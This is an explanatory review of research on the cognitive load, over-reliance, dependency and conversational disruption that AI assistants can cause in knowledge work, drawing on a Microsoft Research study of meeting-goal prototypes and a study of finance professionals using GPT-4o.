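# Cognitive burden, dependency and disrupted conversation as costs of AI assistance in knowledge work

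## AI assistance at work and three costs it can carry

AI assistants are now ordinary office software. They draft and summarise documents, answer questions, take meeting notes and sometimes offer unrequested help. Researchers have studied whether this assistance makes work faster or better, as well as its drawbacks for the people who receive it, including when it is accurate and welcome. Someone has to read and judge what the assistant produces, people may come to depend on it, and it can interrupt group conversations. Most of the people concerned are knowledge workers, such as analysts, programmers, researchers and managers, whose main job is to handle information.

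An invented meeting can show all three costs. Six people are on a video call to decide whether to launch a product abroad in March. One of them asks when a new customs rule takes effect. Nobody knows, and the conversation moves on to shipping costs. Twenty seconds later, an assistant posts the date in the meeting chat, with a short explanation of the rule and a link. The message is correct, and the group needs it. But a woman who joined the team last week was working hard to follow the argument about shipping, and after reading the message she can no longer tell what her colleagues disagree about. The project manager sees that an answer has arrived and, without reading it, adds a thumbs-up and enters the March launch in his plan. The man who was speaking notices that everyone is looking at the chat and stops, and the group takes half a minute to pick up the discussion again.

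The scene is close to a feature that Microsoft plans to add to Teams, its meeting software, from early February 2027. The Teams assistant would answer factual questions that participants leave unanswered by searching the web and posting the result in the chat. In its notice to administrators, *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026), Microsoft presents the feature as a way to reduce interruptions and says it expects such answers less than once per meeting.

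### Who decides when help arrives

Some assistants respond only when asked. With Ask Gemini in Google Meet, a video-call program, a participant opens a side panel, picks or types a request, such as for a recap of what someone said, and reads an answer that Google says nobody else can see. The user chooses when to ask, but has to notice that help would be useful, put the request into words and read the reply while other people are talking.

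Proactive assistance is help that an AI offers without waiting for a request. Facilitator, the Teams assistant that Microsoft is extending, already does a good deal of this. If it finds no agenda, it posts a message asking participants to define goals for the meeting. If it finds one, it posts the agenda in the chat and shows a timer, and it alerts everybody when the meeting overruns, as Microsoft describes it. Each of these messages is an AI prompt, in the sense of a message, question or suggestion that an AI puts to a person. (Software companies often use "prompt" for what the person types, which is a request.)

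An ambient display continuously shows information at the edge of attention without requiring a response. The company Read AI offers a live meeting dashboard with a running transcript and a bullet-point summary that grows about once a minute. According to Read AI, the dashboard also shows engagement and sentiment scores and each participant's share of the talking.

Few products offer only one kind of assistance. Facilitator also answers typed questions and displays live notes. At the end of August 2026, Google (2026) began adding an unrequested "nudge" to Ask Gemini. When somebody in the meeting says "Next slide please", the presenter sees an offer to let a colleague co-present with one click. Evidence about proactive help therefore applies to particular messages and may not apply to everything else the same product does.

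### Working memory and cognitive load

Psychologists usually explain the newcomer's trouble by the small capacity of working memory, where people hold and combine information while they are using it. According to *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals*, a study of algebra teaching, George Miller estimated that working memory can process about seven units at a time, and Nelson Cowan estimated about four. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist John Sweller and others built cognitive load theory on this limit, at first to improve teaching.

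The limit applies to new information. A person recalls information already organised in long-term memory as a single unit, however much it contains. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) gives the example of the word "characteristics". A fluent reader recognises the whole word, while someone learning to read English has to assemble it from squiggles and may have no working memory left for the rest of the sentence.

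Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its surroundings place on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task itself and depends on how many connected elements a person must keep in mind at once. In *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026) note that a spreadsheet user can learn the bold button in isolation but must keep several connected things in mind to draw a chart. Extraneous load is the avoidable part, and it comes from what information is presented, how and when. A common source is split attention, where people have to piece together material from different windows or parts of a screen. The two loads add up, as *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* explains, so a small extraneous load may be harmless during an easy task but very harmful during a hard one.

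In the invented meeting, the shipping argument involves two carriers, a price and a deadline. The colleague who negotiated with the carriers holds all this in mind as one familiar problem, while the newcomer holds every piece separately, along with the names of people she met on Monday. Only the colleague has room for the message when it arrives. The effort of taking in the date is arguably intrinsic, because the date is part of the decision. The effort of moving from speech to the chat window and matching the answer to a question from twenty seconds ago is extraneous.

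Effort can also be useful. Sweller and colleagues once counted "germane" load, the effort that goes into learning, as a third kind of cognitive load that added to the total. They now treat it as the share of working memory that deals with the task itself. Either way, an assistant that lowers a person's total effort may be removing unnecessary work or the thinking that would have led that person to understand something.

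### How researchers measure load

Many of the classic experiments on cognitive load did not measure it. As Sweller and colleagues acknowledge, researchers changed the teaching material and treated better learning as evidence for the theory. This method is risky for studying AI assistants, because a better result may only mean that the software did the work. Performance was still the most frequent measure (19%) in the 87 experiments on software interfaces that Darejeh and colleagues reviewed, ahead of the NASA-TLX questionnaire (12%) and eye fixations (11%).

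NASA-TLX asks people to rate a task they have just finished for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own success. It takes little effort to administer, and it does not disturb the task because people complete it afterwards. But a rating given afterwards can hide a bad half-minute in an hour that was mostly fine. It also does not separate the difficulty of the work from the difficulty the assistant added.

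Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, chose not to use NASA-TLX because they wanted to distinguish kinds of load. They had 30 students at the University of Michigan take notes on three lecture videos of about nine minutes each, with a different level of AI help for each video: a raw transcript, a short summary about every 15 seconds, or finished, structured notes every minute or two. The students' single ratings of mental effort on a nine-point scale averaged 5.17, 4.53 and 4.60, differences that could easily be due to chance. That general question alone would have shown no effect on load, but a narrower one about the effort of reading the AI's text clearly separated the conditions, with the transcript scoring 4.57 out of 7 and the finished notes 2.93.

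Bodily signals do not depend on memory. Eye trackers, scalp electrodes (EEG) and heart-rate sensors record throughout the task, so they can catch the half-minute that a questionnaire misses. But their readings are harder to interpret. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light and under stress, and the muscle movements of speech disturb an EEG trace, which makes EEG difficult to use in meetings. Even when mental load does spike, these signals do not show whether the person was struggling with shipping costs or with the chat window.

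Transcripts are the easiest source to collect where software already records the meeting. Researchers can search them for long pauses, abandoned sentences, or questions that somebody has to repeat. But transcripts capture trouble only when someone voices it, and the newcomer said nothing. The commercial scores can have the same gap. Read AI's dashboard shows an engagement figure beside each name, which is based only on when that person was speaking.

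### Reliance, over-reliance and dependency

None of these measures would identify the project manager's difficulty, because his load was low throughout. His difficulty concerns reliance, which is often sensible. For example, an accountant who has an assistant add up expense claims can be right to rely on it. For months she has compared its totals with the bank statement, which would expose an error within days, and when the assistant is down she adds up the column herself as quickly as she ever did.

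Over-reliance means accepting AI output that one should have rejected or checked. The manager over-relied even though the message was correct, because a launch depended on it and reading it would have taken ten seconds. Judging such cases requires some idea of how much effort a check would take and how much harm an error would do, and data on behaviour often include neither. Microsoft Research's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* (2025) summarises a survey of 319 professionals in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues, in *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, add that people may review output less critically when they regard a task as low-stakes. Over-reliance would produce both patterns, but so would sensibly saving checks for the work where they matter. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to know which outputs were wrong,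 or at least which ones should have been checked.

Dependency is a lasting state in which a person does worse, or gives up sooner, without the assistant. It is distinct from over-reliance, since a person can accept one bad answer without lasting harm, while someone who checks every line can still forget how to write a first draft. Detecting dependency requires testing people without the assistant. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which students who had worked with an AI tool scored 17% lower after it was removed than students who had never had access. The result illustrates the concern but does not establish that office workers become dependent, because a single test cannot show how long a deficit lasts, and a student who never acquired a skill differs from a professional who might lose one.

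### Conversation flow and the assistance dilemma

The man who stopped talking lost conversation flow, the smooth exchange of turns with short gaps and a shared topic. He was neither overloaded nor over-reliant. People take turns without anyone directing them, and research on turn-taking has described in some detail how they do it. A written message has no natural place in that sequence. Listeners who read it miss part of what the speaker is saying, and the speaker sees their attention shift and has to guess whether to wait.

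Designers who try to solve these problems by making help less demanding face the assistance dilemma. Giving answers saves effort but discourages thinking, and withholding them does the reverse. The idea comes from research on tutoring software, and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites 2007 work by Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven as an early statement of it.

In the note-taking experiment, students took a short test without their notes after each video. They averaged 10.28 points after using the finished notes and 13.88 after using the short summaries, with the transcript in between. Chen and colleagues then let them revise their answers with the notes open, which should have favoured the finished notes, but the gap narrowed only slightly (12.12 against 15.29). A likely explanation is that the students did less with the finished notes. They edited only 8% of the points they took from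 them, compared with 40% of the summaries they pulled into their own notes. Errors by the AI do not explain the gap, since the researchers had checked the summaries and notes by hand. The students still liked the finished notes best, and they rated reading them as a better aid to understanding than reading the transcript, although they scored higher with the transcript.

The middle option performed best, so the result does not favour withholding help in itself. The summaries appeared within seconds and the finished notes after a minute or more, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of help from the effect of its timing. It also had no condition without AI. Students facing a test have a reason to remember the material, which a manager reading the minutes may not have.

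The three costs are worth studying together because a design that lowers one often raises another. In *Are We On Track?* (Chen, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2025), another study led by Xinyue Chen, 15 employees of a technology company tried two assistants on recordings of their own meetings. Some found a quiet display overwhelming or trusted its contents without checking them, while others found an assistant that asked questions disruptive. The meeting about the March launch involves the same tradeoff. If the answer goes to a side panel, the speaker can finish his sentence, but everyone has one more thing to watch, and the manager has even less reason to read the answer closely. If the assistant asks the group a question instead, people have to think, and the conversation stops while they do. The assistant could also wait until the end of the call to give the date, which would avoid interrupting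 anyone, but by then the launch would already be in the plan.

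## A study of two AI assistants on recordings of real meetings

Chen and colleagues studied whether AI could help people keep a meeting's goals in view during it. Employees in the study found one assistant overwhelming and the other disruptive. In discussing the results, Chen and colleagues list "cognitive burden, dependency, disrupted conversation flow" among the problems that participants raised. The study consists of interviews, so it cannot establish how large any of these costs is. Its strength is that the same people tried two opposite designs on meetings they had attended.

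Of the 15 participants, 11 worked in research and 11 were not managers. Each supplied a recording and transcript of a real meeting. Some had attended the same meeting, so there were 12 in all. The meetings had two to 24 people and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Everyone present had to agree to share the recording, and it could not contain confidential information, so the sample leaves out many of the meetings where a badly judged interruption would do the most damage. All six of the study's researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells meeting assistants, when they did the study.

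The recordings support the idea that meetings often lack clear goals. An agenda lists what people will discuss, while a goal is what they want to achieve by the end. Somebody went through the topics aloud at the start of eight of the 12 meetings, and five had a written agenda, but people stated a goal in only four. In three meetings the goal took shape only during the conversation, and new topics came up in seven. People who noticed the talk drifting did not always mention it. One participant kept quiet because somebody else was leading the meeting. Software that checks whether a group is on track would have had to guess the goal in most of these meetings.

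### How the two prototypes worked

Both prototypes processed the transcript turn by turn while the recording played. The ambient display used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which newer models have since surpassed.

The ambient display fills a sidebar to the right of the meeting video. After each turn in the conversation, the model compares it with the earlier turns. If the subject has changed, the model summarises the key points and adds a topic to a chronological column. It also infers goals from the conversation and lists them in a second column, each in its own colour. The model works out which topics contribute to which goals, and the program draws coloured bands between them. In the invented meeting about the March launch, bands might connect "customs rule" and "shipping costs" to "decide on the launch date", while a digression about office furniture would have no band. Users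 can click on a topic for details, but they never have to respond.

The questioner stays out of sight until it detects one of two conditions:

1. Five minutes have passed and the group has not established a clear goal.
2. The discussion is drifting away from the main goal that the AI has inferred.

One AI agent checks for these conditions and decides when to ask a question, and a second writes the question to suit the meeting. In the first case, the question names the topic so far and asks, roughly, "What does success look like for this meeting?" In the second, it names the topic and the inferred goal, and asks whether they fit and how the group could get back on track. Each person then votes to discuss the question, agrees with it but carries on, or rejects it because the meeting is on track. If most people vote to discuss it, the group does so and the AI summarises the discussion. Chen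 and colleagues deliberately made this prototype intrusive.

The first condition resembles Facilitator's request for goals in Teams, but Microsoft says that request depends on whether the invitation or the meeting notes contain an agenda. Facilitator therefore wouldn't ask for goals from a group that had a full agenda but no idea what it wanted to decide.

The display interprets a great deal without requiring a reply, while the questioner interprets less but requires one. Because the prototypes differ in both ways, participants' complaints about either one could have been caused by the interruption or by the amount of thinking that the AI did for them. The study did not test a quiet question at the side of the screen or an interruption that delivers a finished answer, like the message about the customs rule.

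Each participant spent about an hour on a video call with a researcher. After a short demonstration, they watched two or three five-minute stretches of their own meeting with one prototype running, then tried the other. They could also skip around the rest of the recording. The researchers asked them to imagine the meeting was live and say how they would react. The vote and the summary of the group's discussion were simulated, so no group stopped to reflect because of a question.

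The researchers chose parts of the recordings in which the AI did something, such as finding a new goal or judging that a question was due. That was a sensible use of an hour, but it means the study can't show how often the question-asking assistant would interrupt a whole meeting, or how often it would stay silent when a group needed help.

### What participants liked

Clarifying goals was the main attraction for 11 of the 15. Thirteen participants began by asking what the meeting was trying to achieve when they used the questioner, while 10 began by interpreting the goals the AI had supplied when they used the display. The assistance dilemma predicts this pattern, but it is not surprising that people thought about a meeting's purpose just after a question about it.

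While using the display, four participants noticed digressions that they had missed at the time, and one realised that the team had spent a long time on a fairly unimportant computing question. The study had no session without AI for comparison, so watching any recording of a meeting might have the same effect. The questioner more often made people want to act at once. One participant, for example, would have asked the team whether a colleague with more relevant material should speak first.

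Thinking about goals does not necessarily lead to better meetings. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Attention to Workplace Meeting Goals*, tested whether it does, without AI, in a randomised trial with 361 employees and 7,196 meetings. Five minutes before a meeting, the treatment group received a short survey about what success would look like. They rated their meetings' effectiveness 0.07 points higher on a six-point scale than the control group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The trial does not settle the question, because people completed more than half of these surveys over 15 minutes late, and a survey that both groups received after meetings may have made the control group think about goals too. Still, the result is a reason not to treat enthusiasm in interviews as evidence of better meetings.

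In another field study, *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), people said they became more mindful in meetings after feedback from an AI agent called Emily, but the researchers found no measurable difference in meeting quality.

Participants also hoped that an AI could say what a colleague would rather not. Nine of the 15 thought the prototypes could help a group share responsibility for staying on track, and five saw the AI as a kind of mediator. One participant, who was watching a recording with a researcher, said that it "prompted us to reconsider a point without anyone feeling attacked". The colleagues in the recording never saw the AI's question, so the participant was predicting how they would have felt.

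Other participants predicted the reverse. Six of the 11 non-managers feared that the questioner would expose them as off-topic in front of the team, and worried about looking unprofessional or wasting other people's time. Three of these six were also among the five who valued the AI as a mediator. The two views are consistent, because a question from the AI may spare someone from having to raise the problem, but everybody can still see whose remarks prompted the question.

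The display caused a milder version of the same discomfort. Four of the 11 felt it could reveal how little they had contributed, and one felt a need to say more just to keep up. Three of the four managers worried that junior colleagues would have even less of a voice if managers alone decided when the group should stop and reflect. Two worried that leaving the decision to everyone would disrupt the meeting.

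### Opposite complaints

Most of the other complaints form pairs, in which each prototype avoids the other's fault.

| | Ambient display | Questioner |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Too much to take in during a discussion (5 of 15) | Questions too generic or off the point to help (6 of 15) |
| Attention | Easy to overlook or ignore (6 of 15) | Intrusive (4 of 15), or creating pressure to answer (5 of 15) |
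| Errors | AI-inferred goals accepted uncritically (6 of 15) | Sharp irritation at mistakes (6 of 15) |

The differences between four, five and six people are not meaningful here because the interviews were open-ended, so somebody who never mentioned overload may still have felt it. Chow, Rutishauser and colleagues (2025) report the same kind of counts in *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* and caution that they are a poor guide to how common a view is.

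One participant was overloaded by the display and also found the questions too generic to guide the discussion, so the complaints about too much and too little information did not come from two separate groups with different tastes. The display was hard to use partly because its short topic labels were too abstract to mean much, and opening the details would have taken attention away from the conversation. One person said, "Skimming already maxes out the cognitive load." The researchers did not measure load, so such remarks are the study's only evidence on it. They could understate the load in a live meeting, because participants did not have to follow an unfamiliar argument or prepare their next remark, or overstate it, because a researcher was asking them about a new interface that they might otherwise have ignored.

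Live use can be studied, at least for a simpler display. Chow and colleagues gave 18 knowledge workers a sidebar that showed their own smiling, nodding, gaze and posture. Participants ran it in 279 real online meetings, with the feedback switched on in 173. Six people volunteered that it was too subtle to distract them. Several didn't notice it in some meetings, particularly one-to-one conversations, where they were too busy talking to look. This makes the complaint that people overlook a quiet display more credible. The findings are weaker evidence about overload, because four small indicators are much easier to take in than a growing map of topics and goals. The sidebar also avoided a practical obstacle that Chen and colleagues faced, because it analysed webcam images on the user's own computer and collected no speech, whereas a topic map needs everyone's words.

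The evidence on interruption is weaker, because the colleagues were in a recording and carried on whatever the participant clicked. Four participants judged the questions intrusive, and others felt that they had to respond and would then need time to refocus. People who spend much of their working lives in meetings can probably predict what would annoy them, but their predictions cannot show how long a group takes to recover or whether the annoyance wears off after a week. The study's proposals for matching the strength of an intervention to the moment rest on the same predictions. Some later designs may disturb a group less. In *InsightToast*, Abolnejadian and Brehmer (2026) report that 16 people kept up a natural conversation while brief AI notices appeared at the edge of the screen.

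### Errors, and the claim of dependency

Six participants at first thought the displayed goals were accurate and found discrepancies only after the researcher questioned them further. They had attended these meetings, so they were well placed to notice mistakes. In the example Chen and colleagues quote, the mistake was modest. A participant approved the goals and topics, then decided that one topic belonged with a different goal.

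This is over-reliance, the term the researchers use in their findings. They introduce "dependency" later, when they summarise the concerns, but that word implies a lasting effect they did not observe. People used each prototype for part of an hour, and nobody tested how well they could identify a meeting's goals afterwards.

Even the evidence for over-reliance has gaps. The researchers did not evaluate the quality of the AI's output, so it is unclear how many of the goals were wrong. They had only the participant's second opinion to go by, and asking about an answer again may suggest that something is wrong with it. The answers also had no consequences for the participants. A person might accept a list of goals after a glance in an interview, but read it carefully before using it to cut a colleague short.

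Few of the groups had stated a goal, so there may often have been no correct answer to find. In their later trial, Tankelevitch and colleagues wrote that current AI systems are limited in inferring what people intend, and that people still need to state their goals themselves. *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration* (Tankelevitch and Rintel, 2026) extends the argument to work with AI in general. On this view, the display's weakness was that it presented guesses about people's intentions in the same tidy form as a record of what they had said.

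Participants noticed the questioner's mistakes, and six reacted strongly when a question was irrelevant or badly timed. One, who had just presented the topic, expected to be frustrated by the question and imagined telling the software that it was wrong. Another wondered whether the AI had missed the point because the explanation had been unclear, which is useful to consider in a meeting. A likely reason for the contrast with the sidebar is that people have to judge a question before they can answer it, but can ignore a wrong label. However, the questioner also supplied less material to accept, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

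Four of the 15 participants complained that help came too late. In one case the questioner's prompt about the group's goal appeared just after the group had worked the goal out. In another the display showed a topic the group had already moved on from, which made it more of a summary than an aid to reflection. Chen and colleagues attribute the late questions to processing delays, so faster models are more likely to reduce this complaint than any of the others. They would not remove it entirely, because a question triggered at the five-minute mark can still appear just as somebody is about to state the goal. Seven participants also doubted that the AI could adapt to different kinds of meeting, such as a brainstorming session whose aims are meant to change. Only live use could test these doubts, and the project's web page, Microsoft Research's *Intentional Meetings*, lists no later trial of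 either prototype.

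## How reading and judging AI output adds mental load

Participants in the study of recorded meetings complained of overload, but nobody measured it. One person working with a chatbot is easier to study than a meeting, because the software keeps every request and answer and experts can grade the finished work.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose an analyst is valuing a small chain of bakeries. She expects it to earn €1 million a year indefinitely, and she needs a discount rate, the annual percentage by which she reduces the value of future earnings. She has 8% in mind. She asks an AI assistant which rate suits a small food retailer and gets a 400-word answer. The assistant recommends 10% and explains why. It then suggests comparing the chain with bakery companies on the stock market, outlines three scenarios for the price of flour and offers to draft her report's summary.

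She notices the answer immediately because she is waiting for it, so this step takes almost no effort. When she reads it, the effort of understanding the lines about the rate is intrinsic load, because they are part of her task. But she doesn't know in advance which lines those are, so she has to judge the relevance of every line. That sorting is extraneous load, because a better-organised answer would have made most of it unnecessary.

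The flour scenarios are harder to ignore than an advertisement would be, because they concern the same valuation. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) tests AI models but also reviews older research on people, including a related 2009 study by Marsh and colleagues. In that study, irrelevant speech disrupted people's recall of words by category more when its meaning was related to the material.

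Next she compares the recommended 10% with her own plan, and briefly has to hold both rates in mind along with the reasons for each. If the alternative is serious, this comparison is part of her job, since the chain is worth €12.5 million at 8% and only €10 million at 10%. A good suggestion can therefore take more effort to judge than a bad one, which she could reject at a glance. She also can't do much of this while she is still reading. The same review cites 2011 brain research by Tombu and colleagues that points to a single bottleneck in attention, which limits both taking in information and choosing a response.

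The mental load of checking the rate is partly intrinsic and partly extraneous. Weighing the reasons for the rate is intrinsic, because anyone who puts a discount rate in a report should be able to defend it, whoever suggested it. Hunting for the source of a figure that the assistant gave without one is avoidable. Fitting the answer into her valuation also involves both kinds of load. She has to recalculate the valuation, but she shouldn't have to work out that the assistant's "cost of equity" is a rate labeled differently in her spreadsheet.

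Finally, she has to find where she left off, both in the spreadsheet and in her reasoning. This is also extraneous load, and recovery takes longer when she didn't choose the interruption. The whole cycle may last only two minutes, but she may repeat it dozens of times a day.

The assistant may still have been worth using. Without it, she would have had to search for a rate herself, and might have read three long web pages to find one. The extraneous load in an AI answer is the load that a better answer would have avoided. Whether using AI adds load compared with not using it at all is a separate question, and much harder to measure.

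### Thirty-four finance professionals and GPT-4o

In a 2025 study (revised in March 2026), researchers had 34 finance professionals do a much bigger version of the analyst's job. Participants had up to 10 hours to value a company with the help of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have long surpassed.

Requests to the model averaged 34 words, and its answers averaged 404. The participants had 1,176 exchanges with the model, about 35 each, so on average a participant received around 14,000 words. Use varied widely, and half of the participants had about 22 exchanges or fewer. Reading 14,000 words at 240 words a minute takes about an hour, a small part of a task of up to 10 hours. If the model's answers did harm the reports, reading time alone is unlikely to be the main reason.

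Finance experts with a median of 18 years' experience then graded the reports against a list of 101 subtasks. Quality grades ran from 0 to 5 and averaged 2.7. Each observation is one participant's work on one subtask. The researchers kept the 1,396 observations in which the participant had discussed the subtask with GPT-4o and also attempted it in the report. Of these, 1,178 included enough conversation to calculate the main measure of load.

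The analysis compares subtasks by how orderly people's discussions of them with the model were. It leaves out the subtasks people handled alone, so it can't show whether they would have done better without AI.

### Estimating load from a transcript

The researchers used the text of the conversations to estimate how hard participants were thinking, rather than asking them. To do this, they had to map out the work.

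The researchers began with a task decomposition, an outline that divides the valuation into phases and the phases into subtasks. One of them, who had finance experience, drafted it, and 87 finance professionals corrected it. The team then marked by hand more than 8,500 places in the transcripts where a request or an answer touched on a subtask.

To measure intrinsic load, the researchers scored each subtask on seven features, such as how much judgement it requires and how closely it depends on other parts of the work, and added up the scores. Experts rated some of the subtasks, and the researchers used AI to extend those ratings to the rest.

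Extraneous load is harder to estimate because it depends on whether an answer suits what the user is doing at that moment. Ordinary measures of text similarity help little in a conversation about valuation, because all of the text is on the same topic. If a participant asks how to forecast cash flow and the model explains how to choose comparable companies, the vocabulary matches but the answer belongs to another part of the job. The researchers therefore added a knowledge graph, a network that links related finance concepts. The penalty increases with the number of steps between the concepts in the request and those in the answer.

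A simple measure in the study's supplement shows how distance on such a map becomes a number. It takes the N subtasks mentioned in one message and averages the distance *d* between every pair of them in the task outline:

C = (sum of *d* over all pairs) ÷ (N(N − 1) ÷ 2)

Suppose the analyst's answer mentions the discount rate and the cost of equity, and offers to draft the report summary. The first two topics are one step apart in the outline, and the summary is five steps from one and six from the other. C is the average of these distances, (1 + 5 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4. Without the offer, C would be 1. The researchers call this measure "structural coherence", which is confusing because a higher score means a more scattered message.

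Their main measure, prompt-anchored subtask coherence (the "prompt" is the user's request), scores whether the answer deals with the subtasks the user raised and whether anything the model introduced connects to the user's goals. To calculate the score, software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It also keeps a running record for each subtask, so the score reflects the conversation so far as well as the latest request.

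The resulting coherence score, P, averaged 0.333 across the 1,178 cases, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.624. The researchers standardised it and reversed its sign to get extraneous load, E:

E = −(P − 0.333) ÷ 0.624

If the analyst's conversation about the discount rate stays on the subject, with a coherence of 0.892 (the study's upper quartile), her extraneous load is −(0.892 − 0.333) ÷ 0.624, or about −0.90. If the conversation wanders, with a coherence of −0.029 (the lower quartile), her load is +0.58, about one and a half standard deviations higher.

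The researchers also counted three kinds of disruption:

- **Task switching** happens when the focus moves to another subtask, typically because the model brings up one that the user didn't ask about. The analyst asks for a discount rate, and the assistant starts on comparable companies.
- **Information sprawl** happens when an answer drifts into concepts far from the request, for instance from the discount rate to the history of central banking.
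- **Truncation** happens when the model leaves out something the user asked for, and the user has to raise it again in the next message.

There is reason to doubt that these scores measure load, because nobody compared them with a workload questionnaire, eye tracking or performance on a second task. The researchers compared them with standard formulas for how difficult a text is to read, and found correlations between about 0.1 and 0.4 in size, all in the expected direction. They argue that the correlations should be modest because the formulas ignore the course of the conversation. They also reran the analysis with 86 combinations of settings, and the main associations never changed direction. This suggests that the direction doesn't depend on the choice of settings, but it doesn't show that participants felt any strain. The safest interpretation is that the scores measure how far a conversation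 strayed from the user's task, which cognitive load theory gives good reason to connect with extraneous load.

### What went with better and worse work

The study's third main measure was how much AI content people used. Software split the transcripts and reports into overlapping chunks of 20, 50 and 100 words and looked for similar meanings, so it could detect paraphrases as well as copied text.

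The researchers then fitted a regression, which estimates how the grade changes when one predictor changes and the others stay the same. Because the predictors had different units, they standardised each one, so that a coefficient shows the expected change in the grade for a rise of one standard deviation. They left the grades themselves on the scale from 0 to 5. The model also gave each participant a personal baseline, to allow for the fact that some people simply write better reports. For someone with a typical baseline, it comes to:

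grade = 2.81 + 0.35 × AI content − 0.47 × extraneous load − 0.15 × intrinsic load

| Predictor | Change in grade per standard deviation | Change in grade from lower to upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI content | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Extraneous load | −0.47 | −0.70 |
| Intrinsic load | −0.15 | −0.17 |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of the three associations. The analyst's wandering conversation would be associated with a grade about 0.7 points lower than the orderly one, a sizeable difference on this scale. If she also used a lot of AI content, that would offset part of the difference. Someone one standard deviation above average on both AI content and extraneous load would have an expected grade of 2.81 + 0.35 − 0.47 = 2.69, slightly below average.

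The researchers emphasise that the coefficient for extraneous (avoidable) load is about three times that for intrinsic load, but this does not mean that extraneous load does three times the harm. The intrinsic measure is a sum of ratings that hardly vary (half of the cases fall between 11.5 and 12.4), and AI helped produce some of those ratings. A rough measure tends to get a small coefficient even when what it is meant to measure matters a great deal.

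In this equation, AI content is worth the same number of points whether the conversation is tidy or messy. AI content might instead have helped people most when load was high, by reducing their work, or least, because overloaded people chose badly. The researchers tested for such an interaction by adding the product of the AI-content and load measures. Its coefficient was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.07, so it could easily be zero. A plausible explanation is that a usable paragraph about the discount rate improves the report however hard it was to find. But the estimate is also compatible with an interaction of up to about 0.20, more than half the size of the AI-content coefficient, so the study cannot rule out a fairly large one.

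People tended to use more AI content where the conversation was messier. The researchers estimate that this extra use offset 29% of the direct penalty associated with extraneous load. They suggest that people may have handed part of their thinking to the AI when it became hard to organise. A simpler possibility is that rambling answers contain more text to reuse.

The linear relationship between extraneous (avoidable) load and grades does not quite fit cognitive load theory, which implies that such load does little harm until working memory is nearly full, and then a great deal. The researchers looked for this kind of curve and found one for intrinsic load but not for extraneous load.

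### Less experienced workers

As cognitive load theory predicts, a messy conversation went with a larger drop in grades for less experienced people. Among the 20 less experienced participants, each standard deviation of extraneous load went with a grade 0.61 points lower. Among the 13 more experienced ones the figure was 0.22, which could be due to chance. (One of the 34 participants dropped out of these models.)

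The researchers also report that less experienced people gained more from each unit of AI content they used, but this result is less secure. It appears in the models that treat experience as a continuous scale. When the researchers instead split the sample in two, the coefficient was higher for the more experienced group (0.36) than for the less experienced one (0.28).

The paper also overstates the size of one effect. It describes an estimated fall of 0.91 points among less experienced participants as approaching a full standard deviation of quality, but the standard deviation of the grades was 1.74, so the fall is about half of one. More experienced participants tended to get lower grades, by about half a point for every six extra years. Perhaps the veterans in this sample put in less effort, or had spent their careers on other kinds of finance. Either way, 13 people are a weak basis for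 conclusions about how experts work with AI.

### When the model changes the subject

Of the three kinds of disruption, task switching by the model had the strongest association with poor work (coefficient −0.22). Information sprawl was also associated with poor work when considered alone, but most of that association disappeared once the researchers accounted for task switching. Truncation did not reliably predict the grade.

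If the result holds up, it matters for the design of assistants. Extra detail about the discount rate would be fairly harmless to the analyst, but an unrequested move to comparable companies would add more to her mental load, even if the idea is excellent. She would have to read about the new subtask and also decide whether to follow it now, save it for later or drop it.

The pattern was different for complexity that users introduced themselves. Grades tended to be higher when a request combined several closely related subtasks, and lower when users jumped to a subtask without having recently worked on the steps it depends on, as the analyst would if she asked for a final price before forecasting any earnings.

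These findings are all associations, and they have a serious rival explanation. A participant who doesn't understand a subtask might write a vague request, which leads the model to change the subject, and then produce a poor report. His lack of understanding would then explain both the change of subject and the poor report. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. Their measure of intrinsic load is meant to account for difficult subtasks, but it describes the subtask and gives little indication of whether a particular person found it difficult.

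Their own analysis of how load develops over a conversation gives the rival explanation some support. Messy requests tended to get messy answers, but after a messy answer, the user's next request was no messier than it would have been anyway. The best predictor of how disorganised a request would be was the same user's previous request. The researchers conclude that people and models build up the load together, rather than the model simply imposing it. That seems fair, but it doesn't rule out that the model's answers add to the load, because someone can struggle through a rambling answer and still write a tidy next message.

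An experiment could settle much of this by taking the same requests and randomly adding an extra subtask to some of the answers. It could also record effort, which the grades don't capture, since a conscientious participant with up to 10 hours could have worked through bad answers and still written a good report.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond this one valuation task and GPT-4o. The researchers argue that later models have similar training and still answer in long stretches of text, so the problem may persist or get worse. But a newer model might better recognise which subtask the user is working on, or might complete several subtasks and leave the user with a whole spreadsheet to judge.

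### Longer and shorter answers

The most obvious way to reduce reading is to make answers shorter. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) attributes the length of AI answers partly to training on human feedback, which teaches models to associate long, broad answers with helpfulness. As a result, models tend to cover a topic exhaustively even when the user has set narrow limits. The paper discusses the effort of filtering such answers but doesn't measure it.

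*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* recounts a 1998 finding by Harp and Mayer that interesting but irrelevant details in a lesson made people worse at recalling its main ideas and using them to solve new problems. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues on conversations with AI, in which longer dialogue and more information raised cognitive load and, with it, people's intention to stop using the assistant.

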